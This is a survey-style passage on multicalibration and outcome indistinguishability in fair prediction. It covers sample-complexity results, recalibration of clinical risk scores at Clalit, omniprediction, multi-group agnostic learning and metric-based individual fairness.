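Later papers mostly use expected calibration error instead. For one group, it adds up the gaps between predictions and outcomes over all predicted values, weighting each gap by the share of the whole population it affects. The multicalibration error ε is the largest such total for any group. If a group makes up 1% of the population and every prediction in it is too low by 0.5, the group's total is only 0.005. A predictor with these errors could pass at ε = 0.01, while the original definition would reject it for any γ up to 1%. Keeping the average error in such a group below 0.1 requires ε = 0.001.

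In *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), Collina and colleagues convert the original algorithm's guarantee to this measure and get about 1/ε⁷ samples. They prove that about 1/ε³ are necessary and sufficient when the number of groups can grow with 1/ε. The hard case is a population with about 1/ε types of people, whose true rates rise from one type to the next. A small, carefully chosen collection of groups forces any multicalibrated predictor to get nearly all of these rates right. Estimating each rate to within ε takes about 1/ε² samples, so estimating all of them takes about 1/ε³. With a fixed number of groups, 1/ε² samples are enough, because one can divide the population by group membership and estimate an average for each part.

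The method that reached 1/ε³ gave randomized predictions, so two identical applicants could get different predictions because of a coin toss. The best earlier method without randomness needed about 1/ε⁶. Tossing the coins once and keeping the results doesn't always work. Suppose half of all applicants are of a type that never repays and half are of a type that always does. A predictor can give the first type a prediction of 1/3 two thirds of the time and 2/3 the rest of the time, and do the reverse for the second type. It is perfectly calibrated, since a third of the people who get 1/3 repay, as do two thirds of those who get 2/3. But if each type must always get the same one of these two values, the calibration error is at least 1/6.

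In June 2026, Noarov and Roth solved this problem in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*. Their algorithm builds a confidence interval for each type's true rate and keeps the predictions near that interval. Common types have narrow intervals, so fixing the outcomes of their coin tosses changes little. Rare types have wide intervals, but each one affects few people, and their errors tend to cancel. The resulting predictor has no randomness, and learning it takes only about 1/ε³ samples.

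In November, Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, settled how many samples are needed for calibration on the whole population plus multiaccuracy on the groups. This combination is weaker than multicalibration but is enough for several of its applications. It takes fewer samples, and here randomized predictions do have an advantage. The table ignores constants and logarithmic factors and assumes that the number of groups is at most polynomial in 1/ε.

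| Requirement | Samples | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration on the whole population only | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| Calibration plus multiaccuracy, randomized | 1/ε^(5/2) | 100,000 |
| Calibration plus multiaccuracy, deterministic | 1/ε^(8/3) | 215,000 |
| Multicalibration, either kind | 1/ε³ | 1,000,000 |

These rates apply to predicting averages. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) covers targets made up of several statistics that build on one another. The rate rises to about 1/ε⁴ for its two-level examples and about 1/ε⁵ for its three-level example.

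### Clinical risk scores at Clalit

Clalit Health Services insures more than half of Israel's population. Its researchers worked with Rothblum and Gal Yona to test an adapted version of the algorithm on two risk scores that doctors already use. The Pooled Cohort Equations estimate a patient's risk of heart attack or stroke, and FRAX estimates the risk of a fracture. In *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021) applied the Pooled Cohort Equations to 1,021,041 patients and FRAX to 1,116,324. They defined groups by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history.

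Both scores were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in many of the groups. The researchers compared average predicted risk with average observed risk in each group. Recalibration reduced the variance of this measure across groups by 98.8% for the Pooled Cohort Equations and 94.3% for FRAX. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, a review of such studies, reports that each group had at least 5,000 members and that the researchers tested the result on 30% of the data, which they had withheld from the algorithm. This is good evidence that the corrections did not just fit chance patterns in the training data. But the test data also came from Clalit, and Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025) note in *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models* that medical models often do worse in another place or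 at a later time.

The second application began in early 2020, when Clalit needed to know which members were most likely to die if they caught COVID-19 but had no records of COVID-19 patients to learn from. In *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model*, Barda, Riesel and colleagues (2020) first trained a model to predict severe respiratory infection or sepsis, using data on about a million members. They then took death rates by age and by sex from a Chinese report and adjusted them for differences between the two populations. Finally, the algorithm shifted the predictions until every group's average was within one percentage point of its target. Matching group averages gives multiaccuracy, which is weaker than multicalibration.

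Clalit put the model into use around mid-March 2020, just before Israel's first COVID-19 death. Staff phoned the members at highest risk, and doctors used the predictions to help decide whom to test and whom to treat in the hospital. The researchers later checked the model on 4,179 patients, 143 of whom had died:

| Rule for "high risk" | Share of patients flagged | Share of deaths among those flagged |
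|---|---|---|
| Model, predicted risk of 5% or more | 15% | 88% |
| Model, predicted risk of 10% or more | 8% | 71% |
| US Centers for Disease Control criteria | 40% | 98% |

(The last column gives the share of all deaths that occurred in the flagged group.) The official criteria missed fewer deaths but flagged far more people. The model also ranked patients well. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 94% of the time. Good ranking doesn't imply calibration, and before the adjustment the predicted risks were much too low. The adjustment brought them considerably closer to the observed death rates. The researchers had planned to adjust for existing illnesses as well but doubted the quality of the published figures. They say the most important limitation is that nobody could test the model on individual patients before doctors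 began using it.

### When recalibration is worth doing

*When Is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic, Nakkiran and Sharan, 2024) compared models on tables, images and text. Models that were already calibrated overall tended to be fairly well calibrated on the groups too, so multicalibration post-processing added little. Post-processing could help models with poor overall calibration, as well as large vision and language models. Ordinary calibration methods sometimes also gave good calibration on the groups.

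The squared-error argument may explain why. Correcting miscalibration in a large group lowers the error, so training a flexible model well has probably already removed most such miscalibration. The Clalit scores were different because other researchers had developed them on other populations. Good overall calibration is therefore less reassuring when a hospital uses a score developed elsewhere.

Researchers at Meta introduced MCGrad in 2025 and reported that it was used in hundreds of the company's production models. MCGrad uses gradient-boosted decision trees to find patterns in the remaining errors, much as the weak agnostic learner does, and engineers don't have to list the groups in advance.

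### Biased data, unequal error rates and the choice of groups

Multicalibration makes predictions agree with recorded outcomes, so it can't correct unfairness in those outcomes. If uninsured patients avoid the clinic when they are ill, its records will show few return visits, and a multicalibrated predictor will rate those patients as low-risk. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept this objection. They aim only to prevent discrimination that arises while an algorithm learns from data, and they call unfair data the most important problem that multicalibration doesn't address. They add that a bank may have lent to too few people in a group to learn which of them would repay. Even with perfect data, society may want to favor a group whose salaries have been lowered by past discrimination. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues suggest applying such a policy on top of a multicalibrated predictor.

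Calibration also conflicts with equal error rates. One version, called balance, requires that people who go on to repay receive the same average prediction in every group, and likewise for people who don't. When the groups have different underlying rates, no predictor can be both calibrated and balanced unless it predicts perfectly. One defense of calibration uses the example of a weather forecast made a year ahead. It gives an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in city A and 20% in city B, and it then rains on eight of the days in A and two in B. The forecast was as accurate as it could be, since nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny. But it isn't balanced, because A's sunny days had a predicted 80% chance of rain and B's only 20%.

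They also give the example of Tay-Sachs disease, which is more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. Lowering this group's predicted risk to equalize error rates would help no one.

This reply shows that even careful prediction can produce unequal error rates, but it doesn't settle who should bear the harm from the errors. If a bank uses one cutoff for everybody, it may refuse creditworthy people in a poorer group more often even when every prediction is as good as the data allow. Supporters of equal error rates may want to change that outcome deliberately, and the authors agree that this is right in some settings.

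Finally, someone has to choose the collection of groups. Rothblum and his coauthors say that it can be very large and need not mention race or sex, which helps where the law forbids singling out people by such attributes. It could even contain every large group that any efficient computation can identify. But a larger collection generally takes longer to search, and no collection can separate people whose recorded data are identical. If the bank records only an applicant's neighborhood, multicalibration still allows it to give everyone there a probability of 50%.

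## Outcome indistinguishability: predictions that pass every test in a class

A doctor tells a patient she has a 70% chance of surviving five years. She will either survive or not, and nobody can rerun those five years to count how often she does. In *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020), Dwork, Kim, Rothblum and colleagues ask what such a number can mean and how anyone could show it is wrong.

### What a 70% chance can mean

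The number could mean that 70% of patients like her survive. This interpretation works when the records hold only a few facts, such as age and tumor shape, because many patients then share each description. If the records include her genome, no other patient matches her, so there is no group whose survival rate could be measured.

Alternatively, one can suppose that each person has a true probability and that the outcome is drawn from it. Nobody observes these probabilities, and outcomes alone don't show whether chance was involved. It may be that all outcomes were determined in advance, even if people lack the information or computing power to tell.

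Dwork and colleagues borrow their answer from cryptography. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string into a long one. No efficient test can distinguish the long string from a series of coin tosses, which is enough for most purposes even though the string isn't truly random. Similarly, no efficient test should be able to distinguish real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random according to the predicted probabilities. A predictor can meet this requirement without matching nature's probabilities.

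Suppose half of all patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no efficient computation on their records reveals who is in which half. A predictor that gives everyone 50% then meets the standard, although every true probability is 0 or 1. The 50% reflects what an observer with limited computing power can know about these patients.

### The experiment

The definition rests on an experiment with three steps:

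1. Draw a random person from the population.
2. Take either the person's real outcome or a simulated one. The simulated outcome is 1 with exactly the predicted probability, and 0 otherwise.
3. Give the person's data and the outcome to a test, which outputs 0 or 1 without knowing where the outcome came from.

A predictor satisfies outcome indistinguishability for a class of tests, with error ε, if every test A in the class satisfies

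|Pr[A outputs 1 on real outcomes] − Pr[A outputs 1 on simulated outcomes]| ≤ ε.

An output of 1 doesn't mean that the predictor has passed. Only the difference between the two rates matters.

The bank's prediction of 50% for a whole neighborhood fails a simple test. Half of the applicants there have an 80% chance of repaying, and the test outputs 1 when an applicant belongs to that half and repays. This happens 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the time with real outcomes and 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time with simulated outcomes. The gap is 0.15, so the predictor fails the test for any ε below 0.15.

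Statisticians had long studied tests of forecasts, but they usually required that the true probabilities, whatever they are, pass with high probability. Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that a forecaster can pass any such test without knowing them. The tests of Dwork and colleagues don't have to meet that requirement. For example, a test may compare the repayment rates of two groups. The rates may differ in some possible worlds, but if they are equal in the real one, they must be nearly equal in the predictor's simulated outcomes too.

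### Four levels of access

The strength of the guarantee depends on what information a test can access. The paper's example is a medical board auditing a program that predicts five-year survival. In the table, s is the size of a test, q is the number of queries it makes, and d is the number of bits that describe a patient. The last column gives a size large enough for some predictor to pass the tests, however complicated nature is.

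| Level | What the board sees besides a patient's data and outcome | Sufficient size of the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Nothing | about s/ε² |
| Sample access | The prediction for that patient | about s/ε² |
| Oracle access | Predictions for any patients it asks about, real or invented | s · q^O(1/ε²) |
| Code access | The whole program | d^(2^O(1/ε²)), for tests of polynomial size |

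No-access indistinguishability is essentially multiaccuracy, which requires the average prediction to be accurate for each group. To check a group, a test outputs 1 when a person belongs to it and has outcome 1. The gap is then the group's share of the population times the error in its average prediction, which is 0.5 × 0.3 in the bank example. Conversely, any test defines two groups: the people for whom it outputs 1 if their outcome is 1, and the people for whom it outputs 1 if their outcome is 0. If the average predictions for both groups are accurate, the test can't have a large gap.

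Sample access corresponds to multicalibration in the same way, because a test can now also select people by their predictions. If everyone in a group has a 50% chance of repaying, a predictor that assigns 100% to half of them and 0% to the other half passes a test of the group's average. But it fails a test that outputs 1 when the prediction is 100% and the person repays, because the rate of 1s is 25% with real outcomes and 50% with simulated ones.

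With oracle access, the board could select patients whose predicted survival would drop sharply if they lived at another address, and check whether those patients survive as often as predicted. This would expose wrong predictions for them, but it wouldn't show whether the program should use addresses.

### Why the stronger levels cost more

The learning method at every level resembles the one for multicalibration. It finds a test with a large gap, corrects the predictions, and repeats, for at most about 1/ε² rounds. When tests have oracle access, the current predictor answers their queries, so each correction builds the test into the new predictor, along with a copy of the old predictor for every query. With ten queries per test, five corrections can produce 100,000 copies of the initial predictor.

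Dwork and colleagues also prove that a large cost is sometimes unavoidable. Their construction uses networks in place of people, and each outcome is a yes-or-no fact about how many cliques the network contains. A clique is a set of points that are all linked to one another. One test counts cliques of three points itself. The next test checks facts about cliques of four, which would normally take longer. But the four-point cliques containing a given point correspond to three-point cliques among its neighbors, so the test can get those counts by querying the predictor. Each further test handles cliques one point larger, using the predictor's answers from the level below. Every test stays cheap, but a predictor that passes all of them must be able to count the largest cliques. (The full proof also has to recover counts from yes-or-no predictions and correct occasional errors.)

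For ε = 1/(100k), each test takes about d³ steps on a network of d points, while the predictor needs about d^(αk) steps for some constant α. This result assumes that counting cliques of k points takes that long. The Exponential Time Hypothesis supported such assumptions until OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026, though the refutation doesn't by itself give a fast way to count cliques. A second lower bound assumes only that some problem solvable with polynomial memory has no efficient randomized algorithm, but it applies only to a much smaller ε.

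The paper concludes that auditors of risk scores, such as those used in criminal courts, should at least be able to query the program, because queries allow much stronger tests with the same amount of computation. The theorem supports this in principle, but its hard cases are artificial, so it doesn't show how often querying a court's program would reveal a fault that couldn't be found from past predictions.

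### Outcomes other than yes or no

Many predictions concern quantities, such as the number of days a patient will spend in the hospital. *Beyond Bernoulli* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, including Rothblum, 2022) extends outcome indistinguishability to these predictions. In the most demanding version, the model gives a probability distribution for each person, and tests compare real outcomes with draws from it. The learning algorithm starts by giving everyone the same distribution. When it finds a test that outputs 1 much more or less often on real outcomes than on draws, it makes the outcomes on which that test outputs 1 correspondingly more or less likely.

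A model can be simpler if it assumes a bell curve and predicts only the mean and variance of each person's outcome. But if the real outcomes don't follow a bell curve, some test may tell them apart from the model's whatever mean and variance it predicts. *Beyond Bernoulli* also defines versions of outcome indistinguishability for predictors that give only statistics. One version requires a single set of full distributions that matches the predicted statistics and passes every test. A weaker version uses only tests whose results depend on the outcome distribution solely through those statistics, and allows a different set of distributions for each test.

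Variance shows why this is difficult. Suppose every patient is equally likely to stay 0 or 10 days, so each patient's variance is 25. A predictor could claim that every variance is zero, which would be true if half of the patients were certain to stay 0 days and the other half 10, in a pattern no test can detect. Tests that also use a predicted mean of 5 days for each patient can refute this claim, because everyone would then have to stay exactly 5 days. The paper proves that guarantees for predicted variances are meaningless unless the tests take the predicted mean into account.

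### Rothblum's summary of the program

In *Indistinguishable Predictions and Multi-Group Fair Learning*, his invited paper for the cryptography conference Eurocrypt 2023, Rothblum presents the results as both good and bad news. Developers can learn a model that withstands very powerful scrutiny, even from someone who reads its code, but the model can still be wrong about nature, with no efficient way to find out. He also notes that at the stronger levels of access, a predictor may have to be far more complex than the tests, whereas in cryptography the imitation is usually simpler than the tests it passes.

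Rothblum stresses that the quality of the predictions depends on the data recorded about each person. A genome identifies almost anyone but is little help in predicting whether they will repay a loan, and the same kinds of records may be informative for most people but not for a minority. If someone adds better data, the developer can use new tests to improve the existing predictor. Each substantial improvement moves the predictions closer to the true probabilities, so only a limited number are possible.

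A predictor that is indistinguishable from the real world also reproduces its injustices. Rothblum describes work with Dwork and Reingold on predictors indistinguishable from a "better world", in which a chosen rule has adjusted the real probabilities. They characterize which adjustments a learner can achieve. In *Learning from Outcomes* (2019), he and four coauthors extended the evidence-based approach to rankings, which must fit the recorded outcomes of many groups at once.

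### One predictor for many decisions

Different people use the same forecast for different purposes. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives the example of someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by getting caught in the rain without one. This person should take an umbrella when the chance of rain is at least 10%. Someone deciding whether to move a party indoors may have a cutoff of 60%. A model trained for one of these losses may not work well for the other.

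If the forecast is calibrated, each person can treat its probabilities as the true ones. If it isn't, a different cutoff for acting on it may be safer. Rothblum and Yona's *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) derives the cutoff that minimizes the worst possible regret for a given amount of miscalibration.

In *Omnipredictors* (2021), Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues sought a predictor that could be trained once and used for many losses. Each user of an omnipredictor takes the action that would be best if its predictions were true. For every loss in a large family, the result must be nearly as good as that of the best rule in a benchmark class, even though the developer didn't know the loss during training. They proved that multicalibration guarantees this for convex losses that don't change too abruptly.

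Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, use the experiment with simulated outcomes to give a more direct argument:

1. For simulated outcomes, the predictions are the true probabilities, so acting on them is at least as good as following any benchmark rule.
2. With a suitable form of calibration, acting on the predictions produces nearly the same average loss for real outcomes as for simulated ones.
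3. With a suitable form of multiaccuracy, the same is true of each benchmark rule.
4. Acting on the predictions is therefore nearly as good as any benchmark rule for real outcomes too.

Calibration on the whole population plus multiaccuracy is enough to guarantee loss outcome indistinguishability, a stronger property than omniprediction. It means that the difference in loss between the predictor and each benchmark rule is nearly the same for real and simulated outcomes.

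*Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, October 2026) settled which of these conditions are necessary. Omniprediction doesn't require calibration, multiaccuracy or even a correct average over the whole population. Suppose half of all outcomes are 1, in a pattern that no benchmark rule can detect. Predicting 50% for everyone is then an omnipredictor. Then suppose we raise the prediction to 100% for everyone whose outcome will be 1 and leave the others at 50%. No prediction has moved away from the truth, so decisions don't get worse, and the new predictor is still an omnipredictor. But its average prediction is 75%, while only 50% of outcomes are 1. It also isn't calibrated, because everyone who still gets a prediction of 50% has outcome 0.

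Loss outcome indistinguishability, by contrast, requires both calibration and multiaccuracy, in forms suited to the losses. The proof needs a mild condition, such as a benchmark action whose loss is the same for either outcome, like predicting 50% under squared error. Comparing the predictor with this action isolates the predictor's own loss, which must therefore be nearly the same for real and simulated outcomes.

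Algorithms that achieve omniprediction through this stronger property may therefore do more work than omniprediction requires. A predictor that is easier to learn could be enough for a user who only needs good decisions relative to the benchmark, but the example shows that it would not be enough for a patient who wants to know what 50% means.

### Learning that serves every group

Agnostic learning compares a model's loss with the best in the hypothesis class over the whole population, so a model can meet this standard while serving a small group badly. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, require one predictor h that satisfies

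L_g(h) ≤ min L_g(h′) + ε

for every sufficiently large group g in a collection. Here L_g is the loss within the group, and the minimum runs over the hypothesis class. Suppose a simple scoring rule works almost perfectly for a large group of patients, and a different one does for a small group. Ordinary agnostic learning could choose the large group's rule for everyone. The new requirement rules this out. The learned predictor may have to lie outside the hypothesis class, since no single rule in it may serve both groups.

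If the groups don't overlap, a clinic can use a separate rule for each. If they do, a patient who belongs to two groups still gets only one prediction, and the two groups may need different ones. Whether they do depends on the loss function. Rothblum and Yona's condition, called f-proper, is that the best prediction for a person depends only on that person's data and true probability, not on who else is in the population. Squared error meets this condition because the best prediction is the true probability. So does the error rate, for which the best prediction is "yes" when the true probability is 50% or more.

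If the goal is to minimize the average of the false positive and false negative rates within a group, the best prediction for a person can depend on the group. The average is lowest when the prediction is "yes" for people whose probability of the outcome is above the group's overall rate. A patient with a 30% risk should therefore get "yes" as a member of a group with a rate of 20%, but "no" as a member of a group with a rate of 40%.

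If each person considered alone has a unique best prediction, the f-proper condition is also necessary for a multi-group predictor to exist for every hypothesis class and collection of groups. Learning such a predictor from data also requires a loss that can be estimated reliably from samples. The number of samples needed then grows only logarithmically with the number of groups and hypotheses.

The proof again uses outcome indistinguishability. For each group and each hypothesis, a test takes a batch of people and checks whether the best actions based on the predictions do about as well as the hypothesis in that group. With simulated outcomes, the test almost always outputs 1. If the predictor is outcome indistinguishable, the test must output 1 nearly as often with real outcomes. The method is similar to the one for omniprediction, except that the loss is fixed before training.

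Rothblum and Yona warn that a developer who wants to discriminate could still manipulate the guarantee. The developer could delete the data that identify a group, or choose a hypothesis class in which every model is bad for that group. Someone therefore has to examine both choices separately.

### Treating similar people similarly

Guarantees about groups concern averages, so two applicants with nearly identical records can still get very different predictions. In 2012, Dwork and four coauthors proposed individual fairness to prevent this. It requires a metric that gives the distance between any two people for the decision at hand, and their predictions may differ by no more than that distance.

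A learner sees only a sample, and a model that treats every pair in the sample fairly may still treat some pairs outside it unfairly. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, prove that insisting on perfect fairness can also make learning infeasible. Under cryptographic assumptions, they construct a task for which a simple linear predictor is perfectly fair and perfectly accurate. Yet any efficient learner that must be perfectly fair does hardly better than guessing. They therefore allow a small number of violations:

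Pr[ |h(x) − h(x′)| > d(x, x′) + γ ] ≤ α,

where x and x′ are two random people. With γ = 0.02 and α = 0.01, two applicants at distance 0.05 should get predictions within 0.07 of each other, and at most 1% of all pairs may break the rule. Fairness on a large enough sample now carries over to the population. Rothblum and Yona give efficient algorithms for linear and logistic predictors. These are nearly as accurate as the best predictor of the same kind that meets a somewhat stricter fairness requirement.

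This answers the objection only in part. The guarantee protects every group much larger than a fraction α of the population, and nobody has to list the groups in advance. But it doesn't protect each individual. With α = 0.01, a predictor could treat 0.5% of people (5,000 in a city of a million) unfairly compared with everyone else, because those people appear in only about 1% of pairs.

Someone must also supply the metric. Rothblum and Yona suggest that a regulator could provide it, or that existing measures such as credit and insurance risk scores could serve. The algorithm takes the metric as given, so if a credit score wrongly rates two equally reliable borrowers far apart, the predictor may treat them differently and still count as fair. Similar people may also want different outcomes, and *Preference-Informed Fairness* (2020), by Rothblum and three coauthors, allows their outcomes to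 differ when the differences match their preferences.

A strict metric can also reduce accuracy. If it treats everyone as similar, the predictor has to give everyone nearly the same probability. In *Consider the Alternatives* (2021), Rothblum and Yona propose a rule for such trade-offs. It disqualifies a classifier if another in the benchmark class would be fairer and the accuracy lost per unit of fairness gained would stay within a limit set in advance.
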